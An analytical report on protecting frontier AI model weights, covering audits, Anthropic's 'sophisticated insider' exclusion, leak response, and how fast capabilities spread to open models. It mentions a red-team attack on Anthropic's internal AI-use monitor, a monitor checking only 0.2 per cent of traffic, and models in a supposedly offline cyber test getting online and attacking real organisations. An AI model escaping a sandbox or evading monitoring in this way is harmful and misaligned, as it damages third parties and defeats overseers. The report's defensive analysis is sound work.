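| Document review | Gaps in the plan and claims without evidence | Whether staff follow the plan |
| Certification | That certain controls exist and worked during the audit | Anything outside the scope the company chose |
| Attack test by hired specialists | A route to the weights that works | Routes the testers did not try or could not touch |
| Embedded evaluator | Daily habits, shortcuts and exceptions | Whatever the developer keeps out of sight |

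A document review is much more useful if the reviewer sees what the public can't. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) also asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate. The 2026 review was about AI doing research, not about protecting weights, but security reviewers should also see the withheld material and judge the redactions, because a company can otherwise use secrecy to hide a weakness. Reading documents still doesn't show whether staff follow the rules in practice, such as whether the second person required to approve each request actually looks at it.

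Business certificates such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 show that an auditor has examined a company's controls. A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers their design on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, usually several months. The company chooses the scope, so a certificate for its customer service may not cover the research machines that hold unreleased weights. Audits also miss many flaws. Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, a personal blog, notes that many companies had passed payment-card and health-data audits before Claude Mythos found thousands more flaws in their software.

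A successful attack test proves that a route exists, but a failed one proves much less. If an attack works one time in ten, a single test will miss it 90 per cent of the time, and testers would need 29 independent failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below one in ten. Readers of a test report should therefore ask how long the testers had, where they started, what was off limits, whether the security team noticed them and what happened afterwards. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI and found several new weaknesses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by rud.is on the report of that name, says that Anthropic has fixed some of them.

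An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require evaluators with "employee-like access", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The evaluator can ask an engineer to show the latest exception to a rule, then come back a week later to check whether it has ended. But evaluators may grow reluctant to criticise people they work with every day, and they give spies more people to recruit. They need to see logs and settings but don't need to copy model weights, and they should be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion without the developer's approval.

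### Signs of hollow compliance

A company can meet a standard by changing what the standard means. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic reworded its risk thresholds in August 2026. The threshold for new biological weapons now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about other scenarios. Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a definition, but if a company would not have met the old wording on the day it made the change, it has lowered the standard.

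An auditor should also examine exceptions to a developer's controls, especially old ones that nobody has reviewed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers. Around 50,000 people used the models without these filters. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the security team had nothing to notice. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The filters do not protect weights, but a forgotten setting could just as easily turn off a limit on outgoing data, which does. The auditor should ask for a list of all exceptions, with an owner and an end date for each,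 and check that logging still works where a control is off.

Some controls fail because nobody tests them. Anthropic ran 141,006 cyber evaluations in an environment that it believed had no internet connection. In a handful of cases, the models got online and attacked real organisations. The breaches went back to April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it audited its tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the breaches to a wrong setting in an outside company's test environment. Someone could have found the wrong setting by trying to open a website from inside the environment. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models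 without cyber safeguards.

Traffic described as "monitored" may also go mostly unchecked. According to rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors checked only 0.2 per cent of a certain class of internal traffic. If it picks requests at random, the chance that it checks at least one of 100 requests from the same person is 18 per cent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

### Who counts as a "sophisticated insider"

One dispute over Anthropic's security concerned how the company defined "sophisticated insiders". In 2025 Anthropic began to apply ASL-3, its own security standard for models with certain dangerous abilities (not the same as RAND's SL3). It said in its policy that it would be "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal weights, including corporate espionage teams. It did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process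 model weights. Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it first released a model under the standard.

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that a model's weights are only as safe as the companies whose machines run them. A senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give that company's own spies almost unlimited physical access to machines holding Claude's weights. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies but probably could not stop these, so Habryka concluded that it was probably breaking its policy.

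Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later said the May exclusion addressed the complaint. A second Anthropic employee also said the attack was out of scope and doubted that a cloud company would try it.

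That defence works only if people at another company can count as Anthropic's insiders. The employee cited a US government definition of insider threats to support this reading. Habryka said that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the policy that way. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from Anthropic's promise, when readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100.

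The employee then explained that they had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with permission to use the weights, and did not know why the policy was written in terms of access to systems. On that reading, a data-centre technician who can touch a machine but has no permission to use the weights would no longer be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic would have to be well protected against that technician. The employee believed it was, but did not know all the details.

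Another commenter cited Amazon's claim that its Nitro system gives even its most senior staff no way to read customers' data, and a review by the security company NCC Group that found no gaps in this claim. Habryka answered that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could still extract the weights while the machine was using them. Research on confidential computing partly supports him, since weights are unencrypted in a GPU's working memory. But neither side cited a test of physical attacks on the machines that run Claude.

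Habryka seems right about the wording. Few readers would expect a promise to stop corporate spies to exclude three of the companies best placed to spy. But the danger was probably small. Habryka estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also thought that excluding major US competitors was fine, provided Anthropic said so clearly. The Anthropic employee was mostly concerned about terrorists, whom the exception doesn't cover because they don't run data centres.

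An auditor should be more worried that someone who expected to help revise the policy could not explain a definition the promise depended on. A better policy would list the groups that have access to the weights or the machines (researchers, cloud technicians, cloud executives, contractors), estimate how many people are in each, and state which groups the defences should stop.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in late 2026

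Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. rud.is counts ten controls for model weights in it, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, a list of permitted programs and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of the ten without showing which six. Hiding weak points from thieves makes sense, but it means the public can't fully rely on any of the ten. Mowshowitz points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the report but did not.

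These controls are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The August report again excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers that use new chains of zero-days, and claims that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with significant access, so by its own account Anthropic falls short of SL3 on insider threats. The company expects protection to get harder as it adds data centres with uneven security. Theft also becomes more attractive when a developer closes the easier ways of copying a model, such as distillation.

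The same report disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be stronger than Mythos and that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic protects even this model only to its ASL-3 standard.

On 4 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

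The rating fits what Anthropic has published about insiders, but for OpenAI it depends on the two unnamed people and Rosen. "Just below" is also vague, since it could describe a company that is late with one inspection or one that has left a whole route to the weights open. Anthropic responded that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to cooperate on the work. UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* reports that security experts blamed the gap on cost, competition and too little government involvement.

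Four days before the Financial Times report, Amodei had published an essay on what Anthropic was doing to improve. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which he called typical of what AI was finding across the industry. Outsiders can't tell from that number how serious the issues were, how many remain or whether any of them offered a path to the weights. The time a hired team needs to reach the weights, before and after the repairs, would be more informative.

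The changes to Anthropic's computers are more clearly relevant to preventing theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods. It is also replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. That leaves attackers fewer suppliers to exploit, but fewer people outside the company will look for flaws in the new code.

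Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this, and that the company would wait longer if its progress on safety was not good enough by then. Smaller research projects continue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. At a pace of five to ten controls a week, the rate RAND gives, a developer could complete 30 to 60 of the 262 controls in RAND's SL3 list in six weeks. That might be enough to finish an almost complete SL3 programme, but it is far too little time to reach SL4. Outsiders cannot check whether the delay achieved its purpose unless Anthropic publishes the standard it has to meet before training starts.

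### What to do when weights leak

A developer should write its plan for responding to a leak before one happens, and practise it with the people who would carry it out. The steps below are in an order that suits most cases, though several will overlap.

The first step is to confirm the leak. If someone has posted a file, the developer can compare it with its own weights. If someone only claims to have a copy, the developer can ask for the values at a few randomly chosen positions, which a bluffer could not supply. Often the only evidence is a strange pattern in the network logs. Suppose the model is one terabyte and 300 GB has left the system without explanation. That could be a compressed copy of the whole model, since a thief who kept four of every 16 bits would need only 250 GB. The developer should set a deadline, such as 24 hours, after which it treats a suspected theft as real.

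The team should start containing the leak while it is still confirming it. If data may still be leaving, the team should cut the connection at once, even though this alerts the intruder. It should then block the accounts involved, replace passwords and keys, and save the logs before anyone wipes a machine. It also has to check the company's other models and its unpublished methods, because the intruder may have taken or altered those too.

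Quick containment helps less if the company is slow to notice a breach. When contractors got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but they had already had access for almost two weeks. If they had copied the weights in that time, shutting them out would not have removed the copy.

Next, the developer should tell the government and other developers, within hours if possible. The European code allows five days to report a suspected theft, but an intelligence agency may be able to find the thief, or the first place the copy went, if it hears sooner. Other developers may have the same intruder in their systems or use the same supplier. They need to know the technical signs of the attack, but the developer doesn't have to name every employee under suspicion. Cloud companies and customers that hold copies of the weights also need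 to know about the theft.

The developer then has to warn the people and organizations that the model could most help someone attack. If the model is good at breaking into software, these include the makers of widely used programs and the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids. If it could help with biological weapons, they include health agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA. A warning should describe what the model can do and what the recipient should do that week, because general advice such as "increase vigilance" doesn't help a hospital with two IT staff.

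The developer can use its own copy of the model to look for the software flaws the thief will find, so that they can be fixed. If it already has a list of unpublished flaws, as Anthropic does, the thief could use the stolen model to rediscover many of them. Software maintainers would then need to be told about the most dangerous flaws first, and would need money and people to fix them. The developer should also give more vetted defenders access to the model, because restricting access no longer keeps it from the attacker. If a state has quietly taken a copy, though, the developer should still not publish the weights, because that would give every criminal access to a model that only one government has stolen.

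Tracing the stolen model comes next because it can take months. A hidden mark in the weights may help if it has survived compression. Investigators can also look for copies on public sites and for services whose answers closely match the stolen model's. Other copies may exist even after investigators find one.

Finally, the developer should publish what happened. If the weights are already online, it should do this within a day, because the people at risk will hear about the leak anyway and need reliable advice. If the theft is still secret, investigators may need a delay, but the developer should agree with them on when it will end. The developer should later publish a fuller account of which controls failed and how long the intruder went unnoticed, so that other developers can check for the same weakness.

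### What hosts and computing providers can still limit

Once someone else has a copy of a model, the developer can no longer ban users of that copy, filter or log what they do with it, or repair it. The developer can still protect its next model, and others can make the stolen copy less convenient to use.

Hosting sites can remove the leaked model file and block new uploads of it. A check for identical files is easy to get around, because changing a single weight changes the file's fingerprint. Sites should compare the weights themselves, since a copy that someone has trained further usually stays close to the original. Even then, removal mostly hinders casual users.

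Companies that run models for customers can refuse to offer the stolen one, and most will, because they have contracts and reputations to lose. Companies that rent out bare machines will find it harder to stop customers from running it. Holding a one-terabyte model takes 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each, but after compression to 250 GB it fits on four, and many rented servers have eight. An order for one such server looks like thousands of others. The provider could scan its customers' memory for the weights, but that would also expose their private data, which confidential computing is designed to prevent.

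Providers that rent out chips can check who their customers are, share details of accounts linked to the theft and respond quickly when investigators identify a machine. This could seriously hinder a criminal group that has to rent its chips. But a state that stole the weights can run them in its own data centres, where no foreign provider can cut it off.

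## Estimating how much delay these measures buy

None of these measures keeps a capability from everyone forever, so their value depends on how long they delay its spread and what people do in the meantime. Nobody can observe the delay directly, because we don't know how fast the same model would have spread without the measures. But a simple calculation shows which routes of spread matter most, and measured gaps between closed and open models put rough limits on the delay.

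### A race between routes

A new actor gains a capability as soon as one route to it opens. Suppose that each route has a constant chance of opening every month, and that the routes open independently. The monthly rates then add up, and

expected wait in months = 1 ÷ (sum of the monthly rates).

In an example with invented numbers, the monthly rates are 1/24 for theft, 1/12 for distillation and 1/6 for somebody's open release of an equally capable model. On their own, these routes would take 24, 12 and 6 months on average. Together the rates add up to 7/24, so the expected wait until the first of them happens is 3.4 months. That is shorter than the wait for open release alone because theft or distillation sometimes happens first.

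| Routes closed | Sum of the remaining rates | Expected wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7/24 | 3.4 months |
| Theft | 6/24 | 4 months |
| Distillation | 5/24 | 4.8 months |
| Open release | 3/24 | 8 months |
| Theft and open release | 2/24 | 12 months |
| Distillation and open release | 1/24 | 24 months |

Perfect security against theft adds only a little over two weeks to the wait if the other routes stay open, but four months if open release has already been stopped. Even halving the rate of open release would lengthen the wait to 4.8 months, longer than with perfect security alone. Effort should therefore go first to the fastest route that anyone can slow down.

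A developer has the most control over whether its own model is stolen and the least over what its competitors release. How long its security delays the spread of dangerous systems therefore depends partly on whether other developers hold back too.

The rates also depend on who wants the capability. A small criminal group has little chance of stealing weights from a well-guarded company, so almost all the risk of it getting the capability comes from open release. For a state that can run top-priority operations, theft may be the fastest route. A developer should estimate the delay separately for each kind of attacker.

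The average delay can also be misleading, because the capability may get out much sooner. With an expected wait of 12 months, there is a 22 per cent chance that it gets out within three months (1 − e^(−3/12)).

### Routes that affect each other

In practice, the routes by which a model spreads aren't independent, because people who can't download a model have more reason to distil or steal one. If blocking theft and open release doubled the rate of distillation, the expected wait would be six months instead of 12.

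One route can also lead to another, as when a company distils a closed model and publishes the weights of the copy. If stopping distillation also halved the rate of open release, the expected wait would be eight months, compared with 4.8 months if distillation had no effect on open release.

The rates also change over time. An equally capable open model is very unlikely in the first weeks and becomes more likely as competitors catch up. As an extreme case, suppose an open model arrives after exactly six months and the only other route is theft, at a constant rate of 1/24 per month. The expected wait is 5.3 months, so perfect security adds about three weeks. If the open model took 24 months to arrive, perfect security would add almost nine months.

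### How far open models are behind

Several groups have measured this capability lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and becoming available to others. The research organisation Epoch AI compares models across many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* includes a separate estimate for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from the AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI (2026) measures how far individual Chinese models lag behind the American frontier. The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research of the lag in cyber capabilities.

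| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability of open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
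| AISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber ability of open models up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's general figures are the lowest, partly because of how it decides that an open model has caught up. For each day, it finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results, and the open model needs to win in only 5 per cent of them. If the open model needed the higher score outright, the 2026 lag would be six months instead of four. That two-month change is larger than the difference between three and four months, which is too small to show a trend.

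Epoch AI gives two other reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, which Epoch AI can't score without enough public results.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take an expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such exercises, and they contain no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance,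 so the measured lag may be slightly too long.

AISI warned that its figures did not show whether open models would soon match the large jump in cyber ability that closed models had made in April. The next two open models performed very differently. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July, completed none of 41 attacks on Chrome's engine, while the leading closed models completed 20 on average. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Kumari reports that Anthropic found it nearly level with Claude Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. Anyone who had used Kimi K3's result to judge how far open models lagged would have been wrong within weeks.

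That comparison implies a lag of about four months, whereas Epoch AI's index of several cyber tests gives six to seven months for the same model. The longer figure is probably a better estimate for cyber ability as a whole, but an attacker may need only the one skill in which the open model has caught up. Models can also score higher on a test by remembering code they have seen before. Pogorelec reports that when the company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, remembered code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also used remembered code, so the effect on the lag is unclear.

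Lyptus Research measured the longest task each model could manage, based on how long the task would take a person. Giving one closed model ten million tokens instead of two million raised its limit from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the study's recent pace, with the limit doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. If open models gain as much from extra computing, an attacker could make up for an older model by buying more of it, which would not cost much. AISI estimated that a network attack using 100 million tokens cost $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

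These lags show roughly how long developers can expect to keep a capability exclusive under current conditions. For cyberattacks, four to seven months is a sensible planning range. The lags don't measure how much delay security and closed research have produced. Followers would be behind anyway because they have fewer chips, and they would presumably be further behind if nobody distilled closed models.

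### The replication of GPT-3

AI developers' leads over their competitors used to last longer. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022) traced how other developers built models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020 without releasing the weights. Meta released a comparable model, OPT-175B, about two years later, but gave the full version only to researchers who applied for it.

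Cottier found that the main obstacles to building a model like GPT-3 were getting enough computing power and finding people who knew how to train at that scale. Most of the similar models came from companies' own incremental research, not from deliberate attempts to copy GPT-3. OpenAI had helped those companies by showing that a much larger model was worth its cost. OpenAI could have withheld the training details, but customers would still have seen what the model could do.

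Two years is a poor forecast for today's models, because far more companies now have the chips and staff to build them. Cottier's method is also stricter than Epoch AI's. He looked for models built on a similar scale and in a similar way, while Epoch AI accepts any open model with a comparable score. The mechanism he describes still seems right for capabilities that need scarce equipment or experience.

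### How fast the cost falls

Even if nobody steals, distils or publishes a model, others can eventually afford to train one like it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halve the necessary computing power every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. They fitted a formula to more than 200 results from language models to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power.

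If the compute needed for a training run halves every eight months, a run that cost $78 million would cost about $10 million two years later. It would cost under $3 million if the halving time were five months, and about $24 million if it were 14 months. Cheaper chips would lower all three figures.

The study measured how well models predict text, and the cost of training a model with a dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly than these results suggest. Small developers may also gain less than the average suggests. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements separately in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that much of the gain appears only in large training runs.

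Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of falling costs in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More actors can afford a given capability (the access effect), and everyone gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead and usually discover new dangers first, so they can warn others before the ability becomes common. But their lead protects people only if a stronger model can stop what a weaker one does. A stronger model may be able to stop some cyberattacks, but it doesn't cure someone infected with an engineered virus.

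If small groups had to wait for training costs to fall, the delay would be fairly long. A group with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need costs to halve between six and seven times, which takes about 53 months if each halving takes eight months. Open models arrive much sooner, so small groups mostly depend on what large companies release. They may not need to rent machines for long, either. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year or less. Once groups can run such models on their own chips, checks by cloud companies no longer help much.

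### What people can do with a few months

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders who already have access to the best closed models. How much four to seven months helps depends on what those defenders do to prepare.

A company can often patch software it controls within days or weeks, while a hospital may need years to replace a scanner that no longer receives updates. Screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences works only if nearly all sellers do it, because a buyer refused by one can go to another. New defensive tools help only after organisations have bought and installed them and trained staff. Laws are usually slower still. The EU spent years writing its rules for general-purpose models, then let a year pass between applying them and starting to enforce them.

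A few months are therefore enough to patch well-maintained software, but only to start almost everything else. The best use of that time is work that also protects against later models. A hospital that spends four months setting up automatic updates and reliable backups will be better prepared for the next model too, whereas a patch removes only one flaw.

### A test of the lead: Firefox

The Firefox browser is a favourable case, because Mozilla controls the code, employs people to repair it and can update users' browsers automatically. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so Mozilla did more than a year's usual repairs in the first month of a four-month lead.

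A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update late. Keeping the reports private used to help because working out an attack from the changed code took rare skills. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox patches, and eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

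By October an open model, GLM-5.3, could also turn public security fixes into working attacks. Epoch AI reports that it built attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Real attackers also move quickly. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes attackers exploiting one flaw 20 hours after its disclosure and another in under ten hours. Those times don't show whether the attackers had help from AI.

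Four months were enough for Mozilla to clear a large backlog of old flaws, but every update still leaves a gap between when a fix is published and when users install it. Mozilla and similar organisations should also use such a lead to shorten that gap, for example by publishing the changed code only when the update is ready for users.

Open-source maintainers lack capable people more than they lack time. A project that fixes ten flaws a month will fix 40 during a four-month delay. Doubling either the delay or the number of capable people would raise that to 80. Paying for the extra people is probably easier than keeping every competitor from releasing a model for another four months.

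Sceptics doubt that the danger was as urgent as claimed. According to Epoch AI, they argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about open models, because OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 itself and could watch for misuse. In August, according to Axios, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

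### When delay hurts defenders

Slowing the spread of AI models also keeps useful ones from many defenders. According to Axios, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. This is the company's own count, and someone still has to repair the flaws, but it supports the claim that open models help defence.

Whether a delay leaves a particular defender worse off depends on who gets the model first:

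months of exposure = month the defender gets the model + months needed for repairs − month attackers get it.

Suppose a defender needs six months with a new model to repair its systems. If everyone gets the model at once, the defender is exposed for six months. If the defender gets it immediately and attackers wait four months, the exposure falls to two months. If the defender also has to wait until month four, it is still exposed for six months, only later. But if attackers steal the model in month two while the defender waits until month four, the defender is exposed for eight months, two more than under immediate release.

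The objection is therefore strongest where the attackers are states, which may steal the model or already have comparable tools, and weakest where they are criminals who would also have to wait for the open release. If a state has the model or comparable tools from the start, a defender who has to wait four months is exposed for ten months instead of six. A developer that withholds a model should give early access first to the organisations that capable states are most likely to attack, including those too small or too poor to apply on their own.
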